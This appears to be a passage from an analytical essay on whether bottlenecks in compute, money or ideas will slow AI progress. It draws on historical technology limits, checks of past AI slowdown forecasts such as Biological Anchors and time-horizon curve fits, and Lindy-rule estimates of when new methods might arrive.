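| Case | Substitute | Money | Buyers | Fast trials | Regulation set pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
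| Airspeed | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Fusion power | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| US nuclear plants | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Drug research | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Transistor count | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Solar panels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US oil | After 38 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The speed of trials best distinguishes the limits people got round from those that lasted. BASF could test a catalyst in about a day, and a shale company could drill a well in weeks and change its method for the next one, but a fusion laboratory may wait twenty years for its next large machine. All the cases where people got round the limit also had money and eager buyers, but drug companies had both for sixty years while their output per dollar collapsed.

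Clock speed stalled even though chipmakers had money, buyers, quick trials and light regulation, because lowering the voltage further made the transistors leak. Such favourable conditions help people search for a substitute, but they don't guarantee that one exists. Chipmakers had no other way to raise clock speed, though they could still get more computing by another method.

Substitutes can also prolong a limit. Satellites gave the Air Force what it had wanted from fast aircraft, so it had less reason to pay for faster ones. Cheap coal and gas similarly reduced the incentive to invest in nuclear power. A forecaster therefore has to distinguish substitutes for a scarce input, which let progress continue, from substitutes for the product itself, which may stop progress because nobody needs it.

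Studies of energy technology support the idea that a technology's physical characteristics affect how fast it spreads and how fast its costs fall. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) notes that small, modular products such as solar panels and heat pumps can spread faster than centralised plants, because each unit is cheap and carries less risk. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that estimates a likely rate of cost decline from experts' ratings of how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site. In tests on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the method's forecast ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with the actual costs. Costs fell for all three, so the method has yet to pass the harder test of identifying a technology whose costs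 don't fall.

AI spans more than one row of the table. Developers have plenty of money, face little regulation, and can test a new training method in days. But a power plant or chip factory takes years to build, and a local authority can delay it. A shortage that better software can relieve should therefore worry a forecaster less than one that only new construction can fix.

### Selection bias

The nine cases are a poor sample because they are all famous. People remember the airspeed record because it has stood for so long, and Crookes's warning because the catastrophe he predicted did not happen. Hardly anyone remembers a shortage that engineers expected and fixed on schedule, or a dull product that stopped improving because nobody cared. We therefore can't estimate how often limits last from the fact that five of these lasted and four did not.

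The databases are better but still biased. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. A forecaster in 1970 could not have applied that filter, because it uses later data. The average errors therefore describe technologies that turned out to improve, and a forecaster who does not yet know whether a technology will improve should expect somewhat larger errors.

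The 13 technologies that failed the test don't show that a fifth of all technologies stagnate, partly because some had short or noisy records. Brazilian ethanol, for example, became about 5% cheaper a year, but its price varied too much to pass. Average cost rose only for nuclear electricity and crude oil. A larger problem is that the data leave out technologies that were never sold, such as fusion power, because they have no cost record. They also leave out products that companies abandoned early, because Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data.

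AI is clearly one of the technologies that have been improving, so the filter matters less for near-term AI forecasts than for forecasts of something nobody has built yet. It matters more for capabilities where AI has made no measurable progress.

Hindsight also affects the table of features, because several entries would have looked different in advance. In 2000 an engineer would have rated the prospects of a substitute for clock speed as good, and in 2005 few oil analysts would have given American oil that rating. With nine cases and five features, some pattern was also almost certain to appear.

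### Whether people give visible obstacles too much weight

That last difficulty is the basis of a general argument against discounts. Analysts can name the wavelength of light or count the barrels left in an oil field, but they leave out the way around such an obstacle because it often does not exist yet. The engineer Eric Drexler says this skews judgement, and he expects AI developments to bypass many barriers that look solid. On this view, a long upward trend usually comes from several methods, each levelling off as another takes over, and critics who correctly see one method running out wrongly predict the end of the trend.

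Moore's law and nitrogen fit the argument well. Its weak point is timing, because the next method won't necessarily arrive just as the last one runs out. American oil production fell for 38 years between one method and the next. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, then stopped rising when no new generation followed.

Forecasters can also miss obstacles. The chipmakers who wrote the 2005 roadmap knew their own technology as well as anyone and still expected clock speeds to keep climbing. Nuclear planners did not foresee how far costs would rise. Anyone who raises a forecast to allow for unseen solutions should also lower it to allow for unseen obstacles. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts showed no bias up to eleven years ahead, which suggests that the two roughly cancelled out for technologies that were improving. A vague feeling that something will run short is therefore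 a reason to keep a wide range around the trend, but not to move the centre of that range.

How much an unforeseen solution can help also depends on how soon someone needs it. BASF took four years to get from Haber's laboratory result to a factory, and that was fast. Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, worked from 1981 until the late 1990s to make shale gas profitable. Over twenty years, it is reasonable to expect inventions that nobody can yet describe. For a capability estimate two years ahead, new software might still arrive in time, but new hardware or a new power source would have to be something companies are already building.

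## How past predictions of an AI slowdown turned out

Since 2018, several researchers have predicted limits on AI progress, either by calculating when developers would run out of money or chips or by fitting curves that level off. Enough time has passed to check most of these predictions. This means checking both whether the input grew as slowly as the forecaster expected and whether AI capabilities then slowed down. Several forecasters were right about the input but wrong that capabilities would slow down.

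### Predictions that compute would become unaffordable

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) examined how long developers could afford that growth. AlphaGo Zero had cost roughly $10 million, and because the price of compute was falling much more slowly than its use was growing, the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that the most a company could spend on one experiment was $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the most the US government could spend was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. On those assumptions, companies would reach their limit in 3.5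 to 4.5 years and the government in five or six. Even if new hardware made compute a thousand times cheaper, the trend would end within about ten years.

OpenAI was more optimistic. Its original analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, called it a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told a congressional hearing that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing types of hardware.

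Carey was right that the compute trend would end, and it ended long before anyone spent $20 billion on a training run. Five more years of the trend would have taken the largest run to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2023. By outside estimates, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25, a thousandth as much.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. If the same trend continued, the largest model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than a year of US GDP by June 2026. A doubling of compute per dollar every two years would delay this by only eleven months. They also calculated that by December 2025, one model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have broken, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth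 of the compute the trend predicted.

Lohn and Musser were also right, although training compute probably never grew as fast as they assumed. Epoch AI found that it had doubled about every six months since deep learning began. At that rate, their calculation puts training costs above US GDP in about 2031 instead of 2026, even if compute never gets cheaper.

Their predictions about AI progress were less accurate. They expected progress to continue but to depend more on efficient algorithms and systems tailored to particular applications, and less on ever larger general models. They suggested that GPT-4 had been slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products. GPT-4 came out fourteen months later, and general models have kept growing and improving since. Compute grew fourfold a year, far slower than tenfold but still fast enough to take models from a four-minute time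 horizon to about a working week. Someone who lowered capability estimates in 2022 because the compute trend was about to break would have made those estimates too low, even though the trend did break.

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) predicted capability directly in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They used 1,058 research papers to estimate how much compute it took to reduce errors on standard tests. On ImageNet, a test of image recognition, compute rose with roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 500 times the compute. They estimated that cutting the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would cost about $100 billion, and that cutting the error in detecting objects from 46.7% to 30% would cost about $10^15, more than the world economy produces in a year. They concluded that deep learning could not reach such targets without fundamentally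 more efficient methods.

The best error rates on ImageNet are still around 8% or 9%, though researchers have mostly moved on to other tests, partly because about 6% of the ImageNet test labels are wrong. In object detection, by contrast, a system called Co-DETR got the error down to 34% in 2023. By the formula in Thompson and colleagues' paper, that should have cost on the order of a trillion dollars. Co-DETR is a small model by current standards and cost nowhere near that much. Better methods made up the difference, as Thompson and colleagues had said would be necessary. The paper was therefore a reasonable warning about what would happen if methods stopped improving, but a very poor forecast if read without that condition.

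### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the next models at OpenAI and other leading developers were improving less than the developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told Reuters that gains had levelled off from scaling up pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* points out that Sutskever was perhaps the most influential believer in scaling. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had been writing since 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, felt vindicated. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into pure scaling and that it had failed to produce human-level AI.

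The reports seem to have been accurate about pre-training. OpenAI released a very large model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a lukewarm reception, and by outside estimates GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. But developers had already started using compute to train models to reason through problems at length, with rewards for correct answers, and to give them more time to think. OpenAI had released the first such model, o1-preview, two months before the reports appeared. Progress as a whole still sped up. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards.

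Marcus has since conceded that he did not anticipate in the "wall" essay how well a product like OpenAI's Deep Research would work, but he considers most of the essay's other claims correct. The claim about pure scaling may be true as worded, but it was a poor guide to capabilities because developers did not rely on scaling alone.

The same forum post also predicts a slowdown, but for a better reason. Reasoning training started from a tiny share of developers' compute, so they could increase it much faster than their total budget. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The post therefore expects horizon growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It had not done so by November 2026, when METR's doubling time of 3.6 months still amounted to tenfold growth a year, but the prediction also covers 2027.

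### The Biological Anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a long report, usually called Biological Anchors, that estimated when developers would have enough compute to train human-level AI. The basic calculation is a division:

$$T = \frac{\log(R / C_0)}{\log g}$$

Here $T$ is the number of years to wait, $R$ is the compute that human-level AI would need with 2020 methods, $C_0$ is the compute used in the largest training run in 2020 (about 10^23 FLOP, for GPT-3), and $g$ is the yearly growth in effective compute.

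Nobody knew $R$, so Cotra made several guesses from biology and took a weighted average. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and differed in whether an AI would have to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. The most extreme counted all the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts the resulting gap between $C_0$ and $R$ at about twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s.

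The retrospective relies on a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 between the report's inputs and Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the slower rate gives 22 years and the faster one gives 12. (Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because the full model had spending growth slow down.)

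Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast compute would get cheaper, but expected algorithmic efficiency to improve 1.3-fold a year when it actually improved about threefold. That error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the forecast and actual overall growth rates, measured on a log scale. Most of the rest came from physical compute, partly because developers trained their models for longer.

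Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on a study which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for human-level AI, since nobody could measure or directly optimise progress towards it. Later research found that measured efficiency gains vary tenfold between tasks and are slow on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the savings. In the same year as Cotra's report, Thompson and colleagues estimated faster progress, with three years of better algorithms worth a tenfold increase in compute, or about 2.2-fold a year. Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least time.

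When Crox put the updated inputs into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the date came out at 2030. Cotra's original version had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra's version for this kind of overconfidence, because it used single numbers instead of ranges for uncertain growth rates.

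The retrospective credits Cotra with the right method and one bad input, which critics consider too generous. They say GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent gain came from reasoning, which a count of training compute leaves out. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Biological Anchors in 2021 partly because new methods would make such counts irrelevant, and these critics see reasoning as one such method. They also object to averaging guesses about nematodes with guesses about brains, since an average of unfounded numbers can be close to the truth only by luck. One answer to the critics is that long reasoning quickly becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it gave AI a single large boost without changing how progress depends on compute.

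Human-level AI has not arrived, so the forecast date in the 2050s cannot yet be checked. The retrospective calls that date implausible based on a comparison with newer forecasts. The forecast's inputs can be checked against what has happened since, and they offer a fairly clear lesson for anyone discounting for scarce compute. Cotra modelled chips and spending carefully and got them nearly right, but an error in the input that had received the least attention shifted the forecast by a decade or more.

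### An S-curve fitted to time horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made no assumptions about chips or money. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons:

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)}}$$

where $h$ is a model's 50% time horizon, $d$ is its release date, $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set how steep the curve is and where it lies. Growth on such a curve is fastest at the turning point, halfway to the ceiling. The best fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Leading models then had horizons of roughly one and a half to two hours, so the ceiling was about three to four hours.

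The fit used 15 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, but in practice the eight released since September 2024 determined the curve. This is because the fit minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, not in its logarithm. A 20% error on a horizon of 160 minutes therefore counted heavily, while even a large percentage error on GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds barely counted.

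A deeper problem with fits like this, which METR gives as a reason for not using them, is that early data cannot determine how high the ceiling is. Well below the ceiling, the formula is almost the same as $\gamma e^{\delta_1 d + \delta_2}$, an ordinary exponential, and doubling the ceiling $\gamma$ while subtracting 0.69 from $\delta_2$ leaves that expression unchanged. The estimate therefore depends on whether the last few points seem to bend, and one unusually good or bad model can change whether they do.

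Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible and acknowledged that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. The S-curve's error was less than a tenth as large as that of METR's exponential, but they noted that the comparison was unfair because METR had fitted its line to logarithms.

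The paper's ceiling was already too low before it was published. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, on 19 December 2025, but the paper's 15 models did not include it. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and even the low end of its wide confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten puts the paper first in a list of plateaus that forecasters announced too early.

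The paper's second model, which multiplies an S-curve for basic ability by one for reasoning, made accurate predictions for longer. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last one levels off, after which only a new breakthrough can restart growth. They put the turning point for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. This model and METR's exponential gave similar predictions until about July 2026. METR's November results are evidence against the model because a doubling time of 3.6 months does not look like the start of a plateau, even allowing for the change of tasks.

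### AI that arrived late

All these predictions date from a period when AI was improving quickly. Over a longer history, AI has often kept people waiting.

Neural networks took about fifty years to become practical, in large part because computers were too slow. Thompson and colleagues quote Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first neural networks, as writing in 1960 that as the number of connections grew, "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive". In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that simple networks could not learn certain elementary functions. They noted that more layers might solve the problem, but researchers largely abandoned the idea because they lacked the computing power to pursue it. Hardware improved about 50,000-fold over the next several decades, but in 2009 networks were still too slow for large applications. Graphics chips made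 them up to 35 times faster, and in 2012 AlexNet won an image recognition contest after less than a week of training on two such chips.

Besides compute, AlexNet needed ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled images. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that ImageNet attracted little attention for its first few years. Still, a forecaster in 1969 who predicted that a lack of compute would hold neural networks back for forty years would have been about right. The same shortage would last much less time now, because training compute growing four- to fivefold a year rises 50,000-fold in seven or eight years.

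More compute would have done little for the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. One of the best known, XCON, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. By 1987 it had about 6,000 rules, and engineers had to change roughly half of them every year. Other companies found that extracting and maintaining so much knowledge by hand cost more than it was worth, and the market for specialised hardware collapsed in the late 1980s. The Japanese government spent about $400 million over ten years on a related programme, which ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

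Driverless cars are a more recent disappointment. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped funding the company developing the technology. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. By 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, but only in a few cities.

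Driverless cars were delayed because they weren't reliable enough, even though their developers had money and chips. Human drivers in the US have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a car that can handle 99% of journeys is nowhere near good enough. Programmers, by contrast, can test an AI's code and throw away the failures. The delay to driverless cars is therefore a reason to discount estimates for AI doing work where mistakes do serious harm and are hard to catch, even if compute is plentiful.

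### Scoring the forecasters

The errors in recent AI forecasts show whether they needed a discount at all, although most of the forecasters were not predicting a bottleneck. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

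Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-level problem by the end of 2027. Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than average but still too low. For example, Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year before then. However, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

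One reason Todd gives for the errors is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the 2024 speedup in AI progress would last. Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the faster new one, and the faster one continued. Choosing a middle path may still have been sensible, given how other technologies had progressed.

Epoch AI scored a different group, 421 people who had answered a survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025:

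| Measure | Level at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

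These forecasters predicted benchmark results well, with two medians nearly exact, two too low and one too high. But they were an unusual group, since most had some experience in AI and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected such machines later scored about equally well, so extreme optimism does not explain the group's accuracy. Many of the forecasters extended recent trends. Epoch AI suspects that the low forecast for Cybench came partly from people who instead reasoned that the test looked hard.

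The group's largest error was underestimating AI companies' revenue, which grew almost fivefold in a year. Even enthusiasts expected much less. A forecaster who discounted capability estimates because they thought the companies couldn't pay for compute would have started from a revenue forecast about half the true figure.

### What a short run of fast progress can show

Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 would have been less accurate with a further discount for bottlenecks. But the forecasts that AI beat are weaker evidence about 2028 than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because the same models raised the scores in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity and brought in the revenue. Eighteen months is also a short period, because a fast-improving technology can keep to its trend for that long and still fall well behind it over five years.

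The measurements are also imprecise over short periods. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* shows that METR's confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so a small gain in ability could move a model's horizon across that range. This may exaggerate the growth in horizons up to late 2024. It cannot explain the growth since then, because the leading models had moved on to longer tasks, whose difficulty does rise steadily with length.

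Most of the fast progress has also been on work that a computer can check. METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful. A trend in programming therefore gives only limited support to a forecast about AI choosing research directions.

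A short period of fast progress can refute a claim that a bottleneck is already severe. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times faster since October 2025, and thought AI doing research had probably caused much of the gain. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a twofold speed-up from extra research labour rules out the view that a lack of compute for experiments would cancel most of the benefit, but that compute could still become the limit a little later. Developers were also adding compute throughout that year, so nobody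 has yet seen how fast AI research goes when compute stops growing.

Someone who knows nothing about chips or power can default to the Lindy rule, which is to expect a process to last about as long again as it has already lasted. In the version that Astral Codex Ten uses, a trend that has lasted $a$ years has an $a/(a+t)$ chance of lasting at least $t$ more. By this formula, AI's rapid improvement since 2019 has a 78% chance of continuing for another two years. The faster pace that began in 2024 is only about two and a half years old, so its chance is about 56%.

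## Deciding whether large investment will close the remaining gap

If today's methods stopped producing better AI, the length of the delay would depend on how quickly someone found new ones. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level AI. Even if they are right, developers might find whatever is missing within a few years, because they are spending far more on AI research than anyone has before. The need for new methods therefore doesn't show that human-level AI is decades away, though critics often conclude that it does.

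### The search argument

The search argument is that only a finite set of missing methods separates current AI from a hard goal, so researchers will find them given enough investment. Scott Alexander makes a version of it in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. The essay is about critics who think large language models can't reach human level. Among them, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects some other form of deep learning to succeed, while Gary Marcus expects success from deep learning combined with something else.

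Alexander replies that even if these critics are right, the new approach could come soon. The transformer, the network design that large language models use, dates from 2017, and Alexander gives a 25% chance of another advance as big within three years. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010 and gives the same chance of an advance that big within about five years. The switch might not cause much delay. Nobody needs a replacement while language models keep improving with scale. If they stop improving, Alexander expects developers to spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, then carry on from where they were.

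The search argument has four premises:

- A finite number of missing methods would be enough, and the human brain shows that a solution exists.
- Researchers can try out candidate methods and tell which ones work.
- The effort that goes into the search is growing fast.
- Funding lasts until the search succeeds.

Funding depends mostly on AI companies' revenue and their investors' patience. The other premises depend on what the search is like.

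### How large the search is

The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so the instructions for the whole body, including the brain, fit in about 750 megabytes. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, takes this as a sign that human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks language models lack this algorithm and that researchers will eventually find it.

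But a solution can exist without anyone being close to it. The sun shows that fusion is possible, yet the wait for fusion power has been long. A finite search can also take too long to finish. If a method depended on 100 yes-or-no design choices and only one combination worked, there would be about 10^30 combinations, and testing a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years. Researchers can find a solution in such a large space only if partly correct designs work partly well, so that they can improve them step by step.

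In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilson argues that a strong mind needs several algorithmic ideas and that people have found few of them. Evolution found them by trying a huge variety of brains over a very long time, with rich feedback on how well each one learned. Most researchers never have an idea this important. Benson-Tilson also thinks the leading developers aren't looking for such ideas, so doing their current work three times faster would change little. Benson-Tilson puts the chance that this work leads to human-level AI by 2030 below 4%.

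Demski estimated a chance of around 50% that AI able to rapidly improve itself would exist by 2029. Demski points out that developers have "infinite retries" and can fix one shortcoming after another, as they did by training on human ratings in 2022 and on reasoning in 2024. Benson-Tilson replies that such fixes let AI do more and more tasks but still don't make it creative enough for science. They disagree mainly about whether current AI has many small gaps or a few deep ones, and a list of its failures can't show which is true.

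Byrnes and Benson-Tilson give little reason to discount near-term capability estimates for scarce chips. Byrnes guesses that the right algorithm could learn to human level on roughly one gaming graphics card, and that finding it depends on researchers who experiment with small models. Someone who agrees with either of them should lower estimates of near-term human-level AI because ideas are missing, and a chip shortage would then lower those estimates little further.

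The brain is evidence only about things that people can do. People complete month-long programming projects, so AI could in principle complete them too, but the brain is no evidence that AI could predict share prices a year ahead.

### Whether effort grows faster than difficulty

Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. In a 2020 paper, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling transistor counts every two years now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, that works out at 15% more researchers for each doubling than for the one before. Across the US economy, the growth from a given amount of research halved about every 13 years.

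Moore's law continued because the chip industry's research effort grew enough to make up for this. Alexander expects the same in AI. A field attracts more researchers as it advances, and Alexander thinks this roughly cancels out the growing difficulty, so the time between advances stays about constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, so the next advance might come sooner than usual.

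The researcher Carl Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that each doubling of AI's algorithmic efficiency might take 25% to 35% more effort than the one before. If efficiency triples every year, it doubles about 1.6 times a year. If each doubling takes 30% more effort, research effort has to grow by about 50% a year to keep up that pace. The number of machine-learning papers, a crude measure of effort, has doubled about every two years, or about 41% a year. On these numbers, progress would slow only slightly.

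If research effort stopped growing, each doubling would take 30% longer than the last. A doubling now takes less than eight months, so the tenth one after it would take nearly nine years. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas is therefore only a weak reason to discount an estimate for 2028, while research is still expanding. The current pace is unlikely to last long after that expansion ends, unless AI takes over much of the research.

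All these figures describe improvements to existing methods. Nobody can measure how fast productivity falls in the search for an undiscovered idea.

### How quickly researchers can try candidates

Trying out a new learning method has become cheap by the standards of the AI industry. A common rough estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or about 6 × 10^23 over the first twenty years of life. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour could do the same computation for about $830,000. One chip would need 48 years, so a developer would use thousands. A company spending $10 billion a year could run 12,000 such trials annually.

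Money helps less when each trial has to wait for the result of the last. If a method needed ten rounds of refinement and each round took a three-month training run, the search would last two and a half years, however many chips the developer had. Alexander concedes that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but says developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the chips to give a new method plenty of compute straight away, but they would still need time to learn how to use the method well, as they did with the transformer.

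Some long projects can be split up more than one might expect. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents worked in parallel to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. Anthropic reports that they finished in eleven days, and that people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. But mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents had an existing proof to follow.

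A search also needs good feedback. In a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to about three by combining 21 separate improvements. They could quickly tell whether a change had helped by timing a run. It is much harder to tell whether a change has made AI better at planning over several months.

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, says in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* that nobody has worked out how to produce enough good training data about making and carrying out long plans. Erdil also warns that more compute might improve a different ability, such as handling longer documents, without enabling AI to act independently, which large economic effects would require.

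### Whether the money goes into one approach

Total investment is a misleading measure of the search for ways to close the gap if nearly all of it goes into one approach. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards human-level AI by five to ten years, partly because language models had drawn attention away from everything else.

Fast growth in total investment makes it less of a problem if most of the money goes to one approach. Suppose a field spends $1 billion a year, split equally between two approaches. If its budget grows to $10 billion and 95% goes to one of them, the other still gets $500 million, as much as before. But it may have more trouble attracting good researchers, who can earn more and publish more impressive results by working on the popular approach.

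Leading developers might also switch methods once their old ones bring smaller gains. Demski became more confident of this when OpenAI did so with o1. But o1 was still a language model, and OpenAI could build it with its existing staff and chips. Switching to something very different would probably take longer than Alexander's few months, because nobody would have tested it at scale.

### The Lindy rule

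None of this gives a date. Alexander's 25% comes from the Lindy rule, applied this time to the wait for an event instead of the life of a trend. After $T$ years without the event, the chance that it happens within the next $t$ years is

$$P = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

The formula follows from assuming that the forecaster is looking at a random moment in the wait. If the whole wait lasts $L$ years, the fraction already passed, $T/L$, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The event happens within $t$ years if $L$ is at most $T+t$, or equivalently if $T/L$ is at least $T/(T+t)$. The chance of that is $t/(T+t)$.

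Astral Codex Ten illustrates the rule with a walker who knows nothing about geysers and comes across two of them. If a sign says that one geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, the rule gives an 86% chance that it will erupt within the next hour. If the other last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

Nine years after the transformer, the rule gives a 25% chance of a comparable advance within the next three years, a 50% chance within the next nine, and a 10% chance that it will take more than 81 years from now.

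These numbers depend heavily on what counts as comparable. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the first neural networks and the reasoning methods of 2024, and someone could start the clock at any of them:

| Last advance of the required size | Years since | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 | 4% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% |
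| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% |
| Reasoning training (2024) | 2 | 60% |

The 25% also assumes that one advance is enough. If advances of this size arrive independently at a steady but unknown rate, the chance of getting at least $k$ of them within $t$ years is

$$P_k = \left(\frac{t}{T+t}\right)^k$$

With $T = 9$, the chance of two such advances within three years is 6%, and the chance of three is 1.6%. Over ten years, the chances of one, two and three are 53%, 28% and 15%. Anyone who believes, like Benson-Tilson, that several ideas are missing should therefore expect a much longer wait than Alexander does. The chance of three advances by 2030 is about 3%, close to Benson-Tilson's figure of under 4%, though Benson-Tilson did not calculate it this way.

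Other adjustments lower the 25%. If there is only an even chance that the next big advance is one that human-level AI needs, the 25% falls to 14%. If developers need two years to turn a discovery into a working system, they have only one year left to make the discovery, and the chance is 10%.

Growing effort, by contrast, is a reason to raise the estimate. The rule counts years, but researchers now do far more work in a year than they did in 2017. If effort has doubled every two years and continues to do so, they will do nearly twice as much work in the next three years as in the past nine. Counting work instead of years raises the estimate from 25% to 66%. That would be right if ideas were not getting harder to find, but if growing difficulty cancels out growing effort, as Alexander assumes, counting years is right.

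Alexander prefers an explicit model where one is possible. Here the Lindy rule is most useful for rejecting extreme claims. A chance near zero or near 100% for the next three years is hard to justify without specific knowledge about what is missing.
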